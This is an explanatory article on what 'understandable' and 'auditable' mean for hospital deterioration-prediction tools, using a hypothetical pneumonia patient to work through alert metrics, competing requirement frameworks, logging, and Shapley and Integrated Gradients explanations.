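# Understandability and auditability in clinical AI: what the requirements mean for hospital prediction tools

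## How a hospital prediction tool works and who relies on it

A hospital prediction tool is software that computes a patient's risk of some event from the hospital record and shows the result to staff. The event might be sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to an infection), readmission after discharge, or deterioration (a ward patient becoming so ill that they need intensive care or die). By 2024, about seven in ten US acute-care hospitals ran predictive software inside their electronic record systems, and roughly nine in ten of those used it to predict how inpatients would fare.

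Regulators, professional bodies and clinicians ask that hospital prediction tools be "understandable" and "auditable". Used loosely, "understandable" covers both knowing how a tool works in general and knowing why it gave a particular patient a particular score. "Auditable" means that someone other than the original user can reconstruct an output afterwards and judge it. Engineers can't tell from either word what to build, because that depends on which step of the tool is at issue and who is asking.

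### From the record to the alert

In a hypothetical example, a deterioration tool on a medical ward estimates each patient's chance of dying or moving to intensive care within the next 24 hours. It updates the estimate every 15 minutes. One patient is a 71-year-old woman on her second night in hospital with pneumonia. At 03:10 the tool estimates her risk at 24%. The hospital has set the alert threshold at 15%, so her nurse gets an alert.

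A prediction tool calculates its score from what staff and the laboratory have entered in the patient's record, and tools differ a good deal in how much of that data they use. DeepCARS, a Korean product, needs only four routine vital signs and produces a new score whenever a nurse records one of them. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation of it in three hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the record software of the US company Epic. It draws on 31 measures and runs every 15 minutes, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024). eCARTv5 uses 97 inputs, including laboratory results, nursing assessments, the time of day and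 recent trends. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes its development and testing.

No ward patient has 97 fresh values at 03:10, so the software fills the gaps before the model runs. Churpek and colleagues discard physically impossible readings as input errors and replace missing values with the patient's last recorded ones. They carry blood gases and lactate (a blood test that tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen) forward for only 24 hours, because these values change fast and clinicians tend to order the tests only for patients who are already getting worse. Suppose the invented tool follows the same rule, and the invented patient's only lactate dates from 04:00 the previous morning. The tool uses that result at 03:10 but not at 04:10, so her score may shift although nothing about her has changed. A nurse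 who saw only the two scores could not tell why.

The model is the formula that turns the prepared inputs into a risk. Epic's index is a form of logistic regression. In its simplest version, logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products to get a sum *z*, and converts that sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of −1.15 converts to a risk of 24%, and anyone who has the weights can redo the arithmetic. eCARTv5 instead uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees whose outputs are added together. Each tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Nobody can follow this calculation by eye. Churpek and colleagues concede that such models are hard to interpret and that clinicians will need additional methods to see which variables drive one patient's risk. The invented tool is also this kind of model.

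The number a prediction tool displays can itself be misleading. The invented tool displays a probability, whereas many real ones display a score from 0 to 100 that looks like a percentage but isn't one. In the retrospective test of eCARTv5, only 9% of scores of 93 or more were followed by a deterioration within 24 hours.

Someone must then choose the threshold, the score that triggers an alert. Gallo and colleagues report that Stanford Hospital chose 65 for Epic's index after a check on 6,232 local patients. The three Korean hospitals set DeepCARS at 90. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023) described the best threshold for Epic's index as still unclear, six years after the index was released. Staffing also affects the choice. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examines an arrangement that the NewYork-Presbyterian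 hospital system was considering, in which every patient above the threshold joins a watch list for a physician assistant, who can see only a limited number per shift. Once that shift is full, a lower threshold lengthens the list without adding visits.

The response to an alert varies just as much. On the invented ward, the nurse repeats the vital signs, calls the resident, and notes the call in the record. Stanford sent the alert to the nurse and physician together and told them to hold a short structured huddle with a checklist, but prescribed no particular treatment. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score fell just under 65 with patients just over it, because the two groups should otherwise be alike. The rate of emergency team calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients just over 65, the score at which the alert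 fired. The uncertainty is wide (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points), and they found no significant difference in deaths. They also stress that they tested the model, the alert and the huddle as a package, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the score alone.

The Korean hospitals did not require staff to respond to the DeepCARS score. Kim and colleagues still found 21% fewer cardiac arrests on the wards and 15% lower in-hospital mortality after they introduced DeepCARS. Other changes over the same years could partly explain this before-and-after difference, and four of the nine authors work for the company that makes the tool. The results do suggest that displaying a score may do some good even when no response is required.

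In the last step, the score, the time and the nurse's note are entered in the invented patient's chart. Rerunning the model on that chart later may not give 24% again. Churpek and colleagues tested something similar for eCARTv5, comparing the scores that the live system produced during 162,335 admissions with scores they recalculated from stored data. The live system had produced 12% more scores, with an average of 53, against 49 for the recalculated ones. The likely causes are routine, such as staff correcting earlier entries or backdating vital signs. Because the chart can change in these ways, an investigator who opens it a month later may be unable to tell what data the model used, unless the hospital also keeps an event log that records the inputs and output of each run.

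### How often the alert is right

Suppose the invented tool has covered 1,000 patients, each counted once. Fifty of them deteriorated, consistent with the figure of up to 5% of inpatients that Churpek and colleagues cite. The tool flagged 100 of the 1,000.

| | Deteriorated | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

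*Sensitivity* is the share of deteriorating patients that the tool flagged, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that were right, here 30 of 100, or 30%. Sensitivity matters most to the 20 patients the tool missed, and positive predictive value matters most to the nurse, who answers 70 false alarms for every 30 true ones.

The 30% describes flagged patients as a group. The invented patient's own 24% is a separate estimate, which is accurate only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that about 24 in every 100 patients with that score later deteriorate.

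Positive predictive value also depends on how many of a ward's patients deteriorate. If the invented tool were used on a ward where 25 patients in 1,000 deteriorate instead of 50, and it still caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged the same share of the others, it would raise 15 true alerts and about 72 false ones. Its positive predictive value would drop to 17%, even though the software had not changed.

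Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. When Churpek and colleagues raised the eCARTv5 cut-off from 93 to 97, positive predictive value rose from 9.0% to 14.2% and sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 38.6%. These figures are not comparable with the invented 30% and 60% because Churpek and colleagues counted every score separately. A typical admission had 46 scores, and a patient who stayed above the threshold all night without deteriorating added a false alarm with each one. Comparing two tools therefore starts with checking what each developer counted.

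Developers more often advertise the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. If every patient who deteriorated is paired with every patient who did not, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who deteriorated had the higher score, with ties counting half. The 50 patients who deteriorated and the 950 who did not form 47,500 pairs, so a tool with an AUROC of 0.80 ranks 38,000 pairs correctly. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance. eCARTv5 reached 0.834 across 1.8 million admissions, compared with 0.775 for its predecessor, which used logistic regression, and 0.766 for the National Early Warning Score, a points system widely used on wards. Its developers acknowledge that part of the gain over the predecessor may come from newer data and added trends, so the gain can't be credited entirely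 to the harder-to-read model.

Staff can learn very little from an AUROC about how a tool will perform during a night on the ward. The four counts in the table are compatible with any AUROC from about 0.56 to 0.97, depending on how the tool ranked patients within the flagged group and within the unflagged one. An AUROC doesn't determine the counts either. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) presents an intensive care model with a respectable AUROC of 0.79. At the threshold its developers selected, the model caught 26.6% of deteriorations and raised about three false alerts for each true one.

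### Five people and their questions

Other people besides the nurse have to rely on the 24% prediction, including the patient herself. Most US hospitals that use predictive software have a committee that evaluates it. If the invented patient comes to harm, a safety investigator will want to know what part the tool played. A regulator may have had to clear the tool for sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration did with eCARTv5. The questions below are illustrative, and all concern the invented case.

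| Who asks | "Understandable" | "Auditable" |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | What about this patient put her at 24%? | If a colleague challenges the decision, is there proof of what the screen showed at 03:10? |
| Hospital AI committee | Which patients did the developer build the tool on, and do ours resemble them? | How many of last quarter's alerts were right? |
| Safety investigator | What does the tool do when a lactate is a day old? | Which model version and which inputs produced the 24%? |
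| Regulator | What is the tool for, and how does it arrive at a risk? | Is the version on the ward the one the developer tested? |
| Patient | Why did staff wake me at three in the morning? | If the tool was wrong about me, can someone independent find out? |

An answer that helps one of these users can be useless to another. A short list of the factors behind the 24% might satisfy the nurse, but the committee would learn nothing from it about last quarter. The investigator needs all the exact inputs, which the nurse has no time to read at 03:10.

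Research makes some of the same distinctions. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, separate interpretability, which links a prediction to its inputs, from transparency, which concerns the whole system around the model, including its purpose, development and validation. They add that clinicians have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients, so patients soon have the same question as the nurse. *Toward a responsible future* (2024) reports the recommendations of a US working group that drew on more than 200 people, including clinicians, developers, attorneys, policy experts and patients. The group asked for validation and certification of tools, national safety monitoring, and proper documentation and training for users. Most of these measures would help the committee, the investigator and the regulator before they helped anyone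 at the bedside.

All five people now have to ask the same questions of language models, the software behind chatbots, which answer in prose rather than with a percentage. In November 2026 the Mayo Clinic's technology arm launched a chatbot that helps clinicians with diagnosis and care decisions (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026, *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*). Two months earlier, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained a connection to Epic's records, the subject of *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026).

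Duke University's health system runs a more limited tool, Scout, which searches and summarises a patient's record and does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that Scout links every claim to the note or result behind it and Duke logs every use. Clinicians testing a discharge summary task in April 2026 found that the model sometimes misread dose instructions and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. They caught it before it reached any patient's chart.

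Routine use may not reveal such errors. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) collected 74,729 exchanges with a language-model assistant at an academic medical center. Users could rate each answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, but they rated only 1,196, fewer than one in sixty.

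## What the requirement frameworks ask for, term by term

Researchers and public bodies have written several frameworks to define what "understandable" and "auditable" mean for medical AI. The frameworks share most of their terms but attach different requirements to them, so a development team can satisfy one framework and fall short of another.

Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022), in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*, propose one of the more exact sets of definitions. They treat explainability as the overlap of four properties:

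- Interpretability is how far a user can intuit the cause of a decision, and so predict the system's results.
- Understandability is how far a user can find out how the system works.
- Usability is how easily a user can learn to operate the system, prepare its inputs and read its outputs.
- Usefulness is practical worth, meaning whether people will use the system because it meets a need.

The invented patient with pneumonia had a risk of 24% at 03:10. The tool is interpretable to a nurse who sees the patient's breathing rate climb and correctly expects a higher score, even if the nurse doesn't know what a decision tree is. A nurse who also knows that the tool discards a lactate result after 24 hours understands something of how it works. The alert is useful only if it adds to what the nurse had already noticed.

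Combi and colleagues separate interpretability from understandability because staff need them at different moments. Their example is an intensive care monitoring system. When an alarm sounds, the clinician has to see at once how the vital signs relate to it. Someone who later analyses the stored data and finds an unexpected result needs to know how the system derived it.

A model can also have some of these properties but lack others. Combi and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts readmission after surgery. Its predictions may be good and its mathematics known, but if it relies on sex and postcode, it won't help reduce readmissions, because staff can't change either. They also describe a model that predicts disease from gene activity and relies on genes that every cell needs to stay alive. It might be understandable and useful, but a specialist would struggle to say why those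 genes raise the risk, so it isn't interpretable.

These examples show a weakness in the definitions. Combi and colleagues' definition concerns what a *user* can find out, yet they count a neural network as inherently understandable because its designers know the function that links inputs to output. By that standard every machine-learning model is understandable, including the gradient-boosted trees in eCARTv5 and in the invented tool, even though no ward nurse could find out much from several hundred trees.

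They also don't settle whether clinical AI always needs explaining. They suggest in one passage that auditing and randomised trials might be enough where a model leaves the decision to a clinician, but they conclude that explainability is always needed, adjusted to the user and the moment. These positions are consistent only if the person who needs the explanation is sometimes a developer rather than the clinician.

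### From definitions to things a team can build

*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) attempts to list what engineers should deliver before a tool enters clinical evaluation, which Combi and colleagues did not do. It calls for clinicians to join the development team from the start. It groups interpretability and understandability as Transparent Design, and adds Operable Design to cover calibration, uncertainty and robustness because none of these is among Combi and colleagues' four properties.

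For interpretability, a team should build explanations of individual cases. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of one prediction. A temporal explanation identifies the change over time that influenced the prediction, such as a six-hour decline in a patient's consciousness score, whereas a list of inputs would show only the latest score. Tools that combine several kinds of data also need modality attribution, which assigns each kind a share of the result.

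For understandability, a team should describe the system as a whole by documenting the model's architecture, training, data preparation and versions, and the patients in its development data. The team should also measure which inputs matter most across all patients, so that clinicians can notice if a sepsis model relies on something unrelated to sepsis. If a tool combines several models, the team should keep the rule for combining them open to inspection.

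A simple weighted sum meets that last demand. Suppose a different invented tool runs one model on vital signs and laboratory results and another on nursing notes, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the measurements model puts a patient's risk at 30% and the notes model puts it at 10%, the combined risk is

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%

Anyone with the weights can check the sum and see that the measurements supplied 21 of the 24 points. If a neural network merged the models' outputs instead, Bakumenko and colleagues would say the tool was no longer understandable, even if each individual model stayed readable. Yet they take their definition of understandability from Combi and colleagues, who count neural networks as understandable.

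Bakumenko and colleagues also require tests of the explanations themselves. A faithfulness test checks whether an explanation reflects what the model computed. Suppose the invented tool lists breathing rate and lactate as the main reasons for its 24% risk estimate. The team replaces both with typical values and reruns the model. If the estimate only falls to 23%, the list was wrong. A related test alters the model's parameters, which should change the explanations too. A stability test checks that nearly identical patients get nearly identical explanations.

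Each component of Operable Design comes with its own measurements, so it needs no such second layer. A team can often use held-back data to correct poor calibration without retraining the model. Uncertainty has two sources that call for different responses. Some patients are hard to predict from any data, and staff may want more tests for them. Others are unlike the patients the model learned from, and the tool should perhaps withhold their scores and leave the judgement to staff. Robustness covers missing data, differences between groups of patients, and changes between years or hospitals. A tool that normally reads notes and vital signs should have a set way of running on vital signs alone.

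Bakumenko and colleagues want teams to prepare Transparent and Operable Design together, partly because clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed treated a certainty score as a kind of explanation. Bakumenko and colleagues don't cover monitoring after launch, but they ask teams to prepare for it by arranging to record inputs, predictions and eventual outcomes.

They limit what a team may claim at this stage. A team can't call a tool usable or useful until researchers have watched clinicians work with it, so it can't call the tool explainable in Combi and colleagues' sense either. They chose the word "transparent" for that reason. Measuring performance in different patient groups reveals disparities but doesn't make a tool fair, because people still have to decide which trade-offs are acceptable. Claiming that patients benefit requires trials.

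Combi and colleagues define interpretability and understandability by what a user can do. A feature attribution may pass every test of faithfulness and stability even though the nurse who reads it still can't predict the next score. Before running a user study, a team can show that it has built explanations meant to make the tool interpretable, but not that anyone finds it interpretable.

*Before the Clinic* is also a conceptual synthesis. Bakumenko and colleagues drew their principles from existing literature and did not test whether tools built on them fare better in hospitals. They call for studies that follow several development projects over time. They concede that small teams may struggle to produce everything on the list, but don't say which items to produce first.

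### The same words in other frameworks

FUTURE-AI has much wider backing. 117 experts from 50 countries settled on its 30 practices after two years and several rounds of voting and comment (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023). The BMJ published the guideline in February 2025 (*FUTURE-AI*, 2025). Most of the practices fall under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The rest are in a general group.

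The experts rated each practice "recommended" or "highly recommended", once for research prototypes and once for tools going into use. For tools going into use, they rated 26 of the 30 practices "highly recommended", including all six under traceability. Evaluating explanations with the people who will read them was one of the four that stayed at "recommended". These ratings record expert opinion, and the group did not compare tools built with and without the practices.

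The drafting process also explains why the result gives engineers few specifications. Early on, the group discarded recommendations that drew heavy criticism, particularly those that named specific methods. It also considered asking for third-party clinical evaluations but judged this impractical at scale, especially where resources are scarce.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) cover AI in every sector. The expert group that wrote them set out seven requirements, including transparency, technical robustness and accountability, and in 2020 turned these into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* (Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden, 2020) objects that the guidelines leave too much to local discretion to foster trustworthy AI worldwide. *A Design Framework for operationalizing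 Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) tries to narrow that discretion for medicine. It keeps the seven requirements, works out what each group involved in care needs from a system, and specifies what to measure, using models for heart disease as an example.

The frameworks disagree about which terms fall under which. The Commission's experts treat explainability as one part of transparency, alongside traceability. Lekadir and colleagues instead put transparency, interpretability and understandability under explainability. The Commission's experts place auditability under accountability, and Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues follow them. FUTURE-AI puts both auditing and accountability under traceability.

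These choices matter because the content changes with them. In the Commission's guidelines, "traceability" means documenting the data, how it was collected and labelled, the algorithms, and the system's decisions, so that people can find out why a decision was wrong. The European data-protection project PANELFIT reproduces the passage.

Lekadir and colleagues include documentation too, but their traceability is mostly a set of continuing activities:

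- managing risks throughout the tool's life
- checking inputs and outputs for errors, and showing users a calibrated estimate of uncertainty
- auditing the tool periodically, for example every year, and updating it when needed
- logging users' main actions, the data used, the predictions and the clinical decisions
- assigning responsibility for maintenance, supervision and errors

Traceability here includes calibrated uncertainty, which Bakumenko and colleagues place under Operable Design. They use "system traceability" more narrowly, to mean documentation of how a team built the system and which versions exist.

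The difference would show on the invented ward if a safety investigator asked about the 24% a month later. With the records that Bakumenko and colleagues call traceability, the hospital could produce the model's version history, its development data and its rule for old lactate results, but could not show that the lactate from 04:00 the previous morning went into this particular score. With the log that Lekadir and colleagues ask for, it probably could, provided the log kept the values themselves and not just the field names. Their requirement that the log specify "the data that is accessed and used" doesn't make clear whether it must keep the values.

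Traceability requirements also vary in how much of a tool's life they cover. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski et al., 2026) reviewed international and EU documents that apply to AI for diagnostic images. International guidance advised traceability across the stages of development, while EU rules required it throughout the system's life, including its use on the ward. Most of the documents apply to medical AI generally, so the difference probably holds for prediction tools too.

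The meaning of "understandable" varies even more. Parchmann and colleagues found no binding rule on understandability at either level, only guidance. The EU guidance calls for understandable information about a system's processes, its output, and how it reaches and verifies decisions, so it applies to the people who write for users. Combi and colleagues ask whether users can find out how the system works. A clear two-page leaflet about an opaque model could meet the EU guidance without letting users find out much about how the model works.

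FUTURE-AI does not define understandability separately but includes it under explainability. The first practice under that heading is to ask end users whether they need explanations and, if so, whether they want a description of the model's general behaviour or the reasons for each result. A hospital whose nurses want neither could therefore follow FUTURE-AI without building either, whereas *Before the Clinic* would require it to build both.

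Usage outside the frameworks is no more consistent. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) lists seven terms used for roughly the same idea, including comprehensibility and causability. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that there is still no clear consensus on how explainability differs from interpretability. One of the distinctions it covers reserves "explainability" for a model's internal logic, which is close to what Combi and colleagues call understandability. A hospital that writes "the tool must be explainable" into a contract could receive a tool that fits any of these meanings.

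### Requirements as features

Asking for a feature and a test is safer than asking for an adjective such as "understandable". The table below lists features and tests for a hospital prediction tool. The tests for explanations, calibration, uncertainty, robustness and use on the ward follow Bakumenko and colleagues. The leaflet and the log come from Lekadir and colleagues. The remaining tests and the choice of main reader are illustrative.

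| Requirement | Feature in a hospital tool | Test that it works | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | List of the inputs and trends that moved this patient's risk | Replace the listed inputs with typical values and see whether the score moves; compare the lists for near-identical patients | Bedside clinician |
| Understandability | Model documentation: purpose, development patients, missing-data rules, known limits | Ask a committee member to judge from it alone whether the tool suits the ward | Hospital AI committee |
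| Calibration | Displayed risks that match observed rates | Group past patients by predicted risk and compare each group with what happened | Hospital AI committee |
| Stated uncertainty | A warning, or no score, when the model is unsure | Check that errors fall as the tool withholds its least certain scores | Bedside clinician |
| Robustness | Set behaviour when inputs are missing or patients change | Delete inputs on purpose; retest by patient group, on later years and at another hospital | Hospital AI committee |
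| Traceability | Version number on every score, tied to training data and design records | Pick an old score and follow it back to its version and data | Regulator |
| Auditability | Event log of inputs, output, time and viewer | Rerun the logged inputs on the logged version and compare the scores | Safety investigator |
| Communication | Plain leaflet on what the tool does and its risks | Ask patients who have read it what the tool does | Patient |
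| Usability and usefulness | Alert and response procedure that fit the ward's work | Study clinicians using it on realistic tasks | Hospital AI committee |

A team can run most of these tests on stored data, but the tests of documentation, the leaflet and use on the ward need people. None of the frameworks sets a pass mark for hospital alerts, so a committee still has to decide, for instance, how far an observed rate may differ from 24% before it stops trusting that figure.

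The table also doesn't show who should carry out each practice. Lekadir and colleagues address most of their practices to developers, and suggest that after launch hospitals give tasks such as auditing and supervision to IT teams or administrators. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 guide for the staff who perform ultrasound scans, assigns several of the same practices, including logging and periodic auditing, to the person using the tool. A nurse can log a response to an alert during a shift, but can't audit a year of alerts.

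### What a study must report

Reporting guidelines are easy to mistake for frameworks of this kind because they deal with the same tools and have similar names. They are checklists for researchers who write up studies:

- TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that develop or test a prediction model.
- DECIDE-AI applies to early, small-scale evaluations of a tool in clinical use.
- CONSORT-AI applies to reports of randomised trials, and its companion SPIRIT-AI to the plans for such trials.

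Lekadir and colleagues note that these guidelines promote complete and standardised reporting but don't give best practices for developing or deploying a tool. Suppose researchers test the invented deterioration tool and find that only 10 in every 100 patients given a risk of 24% go on to deteriorate. Reporting this fully would satisfy a reporting guideline on that point, but the tool would still not meet the calibration requirement in the table.

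Bakumenko and colleagues use the reporting guidelines to define the limits of their own framework. They point out that DECIDE-AI assumes a team has already built suitable explanations into its tool. Once the team has done so and tested calibration, uncertainty and robustness, it runs an early clinical evaluation of usability, fit with daily work and the first signs of harm, and reports it under DECIDE-AI. Separate design studies examine whether the on-screen explanations help clinicians decide. If the results justify a randomised trial, the team plans it under SPIRIT-AI and reports it under CONSORT-AI. Trial researchers can reuse the earlier documentation, because they have to describe how the tool works and under what conditions the developers measured its performance.

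Good reporting helps a hospital choose a tool, since the committee can see which patients the researchers studied and what went wrong, but it can't show how the tool will perform elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 guide to AI in imaging of the teeth, jaws and face, warns that tools with excellent results under controlled conditions may fail on outside data or in routine practice. If a vendor advertises a "TRIPOD+AI-compliant" alert, the label describes how a paper was reported, and the committee would still have to ask for the log, the documentation and the local calibration results.

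## First view: the clinician must see why this patient was flagged

On the first view, "understandable" means that the nurse who gets the alert at 03:10 can see what drove the 24%. The nurse and the resident are responsible for what they do next, so they need reasons that they can compare with the patient in front of them. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) makes this case for clinical tools in general. Ambags, Capitoli and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Clinical Practice with Fuzzy Probabilistic Decision Trees*, go further and call black boxes (models whose workings a user can't follow) unacceptable in the clinic, because staff must be able to justify any decision.

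Knowing the reasons for a score also helps a clinician combine it with other information. Suppose the nurse notices that the invented patient has become confused. If the tool ignores mental state, the nurse should worry more than a 24% risk would warrant. If the tool already uses it, the 24% includes the confusion, and a nurse who adds it again counts it twice. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes the same difficulty with COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts for the risk that someone will be arrested again. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know that can't adjust for it.

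The view that clinicians must be able to see why a patient was flagged already has some legal weight. When the US Food and Drug Administration decides which software to regulate, it considers whether a clinician can review the basis of the program's advice. Opponents reply that thorough validation is enough, as it is for drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.

### What clinicians ask for

Much of this view rests on a small number of interviews. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were residents. The researchers approached people who already knew about machine-learning tools and talked to each for 45 to 60 minutes. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had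 not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a triage score that put a well-looking patient in a high-risk category.

All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinical features drove a prediction, both for the individual patient and for patients in general, largely so that they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They would tolerate a model that was sometimes wrong if they could tell why, for instance because it had no access to part of the patient's history.

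They also rejected much of what researchers offer. Examples of similar past patients might help with a diagnosis, but they did not appeal to people working under time pressure. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an explanation should lead to a next step, such as another test or a visit to the bedside. Pointing out a patient's age is useless if staff would do the same at any age. This is a problem for whoever designs the screen, because the invented patient's age does raise her score, and a list that leaves it out because nobody can act on it no longer accounts for the 24%.

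Ten people at one children's hospital can't represent clinicians in general, and none of them used a working tool. The interview guide also included a leading question about whether seeing the most influential measurements would be helpful and might save time. Tonekaboni and colleagues did not establish whether a tool that meets these wishes is more useful or is used for longer.

*Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and newer survey of 287 people in Romania, 87.8% of whom said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify the reasoning behind it. This figure does not describe clinicians alone, because only 52.6% of respondents were dental professionals. A quarter were lawyers, and the rest were forensic physicians, health administrators and patient representatives. The professions did not differ significantly on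 this question. The researchers recruited through professional bodies and networks and could not calculate a response rate.

The same survey partly supports the argument from responsibility. When asked who is responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 77.4% of respondents named the clinician, but 49.5% also named the developer and 28.3% the institution. Fewer than half were familiar with AI-based healthcare devices, so many were judging something they knew little about. "Verify" is also ambiguous, since one respondent might be satisfied with a list of factors on the screen while another might want an outside audit, which 90.8% supported in a separate question.

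Neither study shows that explanations improve care. Mihut and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated expectations and did not observe anyone using a tool. A list of plausible reasons might help a nurse spot an inaccurate score or might make it more convincing. Only trials comparing clinicians with and without explanations can show which happens more often.

### Reasons that add up

With some models, the reasons are easy to produce. The invented tool uses boosted trees, but suppose it were a logistic regression with four inputs. A logistic regression adds up the effects of its inputs in log-odds, the natural logarithm of risk / (1 − risk). A patient whose four values are all typical has a risk of 5%, so their log-odds are ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94. Each of the invented patient's values moves the total up or down from that starting point.

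| | Contribution | Running total | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient | | −2.94 | 5.0% |
| Breathing rate | +0.90 | −2.04 | 11.5% |
| Lactate | +0.70 | −1.34 | 20.8% |
| Age | +0.30 | −1.04 | 26.1% |
| Urine output | −0.11 | −1.15 | 24.0% |

Each contribution is a fixed weight multiplied by the patient's distance from the typical value. If she takes 24 breaths a minute, the typical patient takes 18, and the weight is 0.15 per breath, her breathing rate contributes 0.15 × 6 = 0.9. The contributions are the entire calculation, so the explanation always matches the model.

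With this list the nurse can check the measurements behind the risk. Perhaps the patient had just walked back from the toilet when a colleague counted her breaths. If a recount gives 18, the 0.9 for respiratory rate disappears, the total falls to −2.05 and the risk falls to 11%, below the alert threshold of 15%. At 04:10 the tool discards the day-old lactate. If it then treats lactate as typical, the risk drops to 14% and the alert clears, but the nurse can see from the list that the missing lactate caused the drop and the patient has not improved.

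The contributions add up only in log-odds, which few nurses use. In percentage points, breathing rate adds 6.5 if it comes first in the table and 12.6 if it comes last, so any "points of risk" shown on a screen depend on an arbitrary order. The list also explains how the formula produced the score, not what is making the patient ill. A sedative that slowed her breathing would lower her score but could easily harm her.

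### When the inputs act together

In boosted trees, the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose the developer runs the invented tool four times, changing only breathing rate and lactate.

| Inputs set to this patient's values | Risk |
|---|---|
| Neither (both typical) | 5% |
| Breathing rate only | 10% |
| Lactate only | 9% |
| Both | 24% |

Breathing rate alone adds 5 points and lactate alone adds 4, but together they add 19. The extra 10 points come from the combination, so any list that gives each input a single share has to divide them somehow.

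Shapley values offer one rule for this. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a prediction, the rule adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when its turn comes:

- Breathing rate contributes 10 − 5 = 5 points if it enters first and 24 − 9 = 15 if it enters second, an average of 10.
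- Lactate contributes 9 − 5 = 4 points if it enters first and 24 − 10 = 14 if it enters second, an average of 9.

The shares add up to the full 19 points. With *n* inputs, where *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in set *S* take the patient's values, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out input *i*. A tool with 97 inputs, like eCARTv5, has about 10²⁹ possible sets of inputs, so software either estimates the sum from a sample of them or, for tree models, uses a shortcut based on the trees' structure.

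The harder problem is what "typical" means. The model needs a value for every input, so the developer has to fill in the missing ones from a reference group. The first calculation used ward patients in general. Suppose the developer uses pneumonia patients instead, and the four runs give 12%, 14%, 20% and 24%. Lactate still gets 9 points, but breathing rate now gets 3 instead of 10, because people with pneumonia tend to breathe fast anyway. The patient, the model and the 24% are the same in both calculations. Both lists are correct, but they compare the patient with different groups, and if the screen doesn't name the group, the nurse has to guess which comparison it shows.

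Filling in inputs one at a time can also create unrealistic combinations, such as dangerously low oxygen with normal values for everything else. A developer can avoid this by filling in only values that commonly occur together. But then an input the model never uses may receive a share just because it tends to occur with one the model does use.

Integrated Gradients is a common alternative for neural networks. It moves gradually from a reference patient *x*′ to the actual patient *x*, measures at each point how steeply the output *F* responds to each input, and adds up the responses:

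IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

To see it work, let *a* and *b* stand for breathing rate and lactate, each running from 0 (typical) to 1 (this patient's value). A smooth model that matches the first table of four runs is

F = 0.05 + 0.05a + 0.04b + 0.10ab

The slope with respect to *a* is 0.05 + 0.10*b*, which averages 0.10 along the path. The slope with respect to *b* averages 0.09. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 10 and 9 points, the same as the Shapley values. This agreement depends on the formula. If the last term were 0.10*a*²*b*, the four runs would give the same risks, so the Shapley values would not change, but Integrated Gradients would give 11.7 and 7.3 points.

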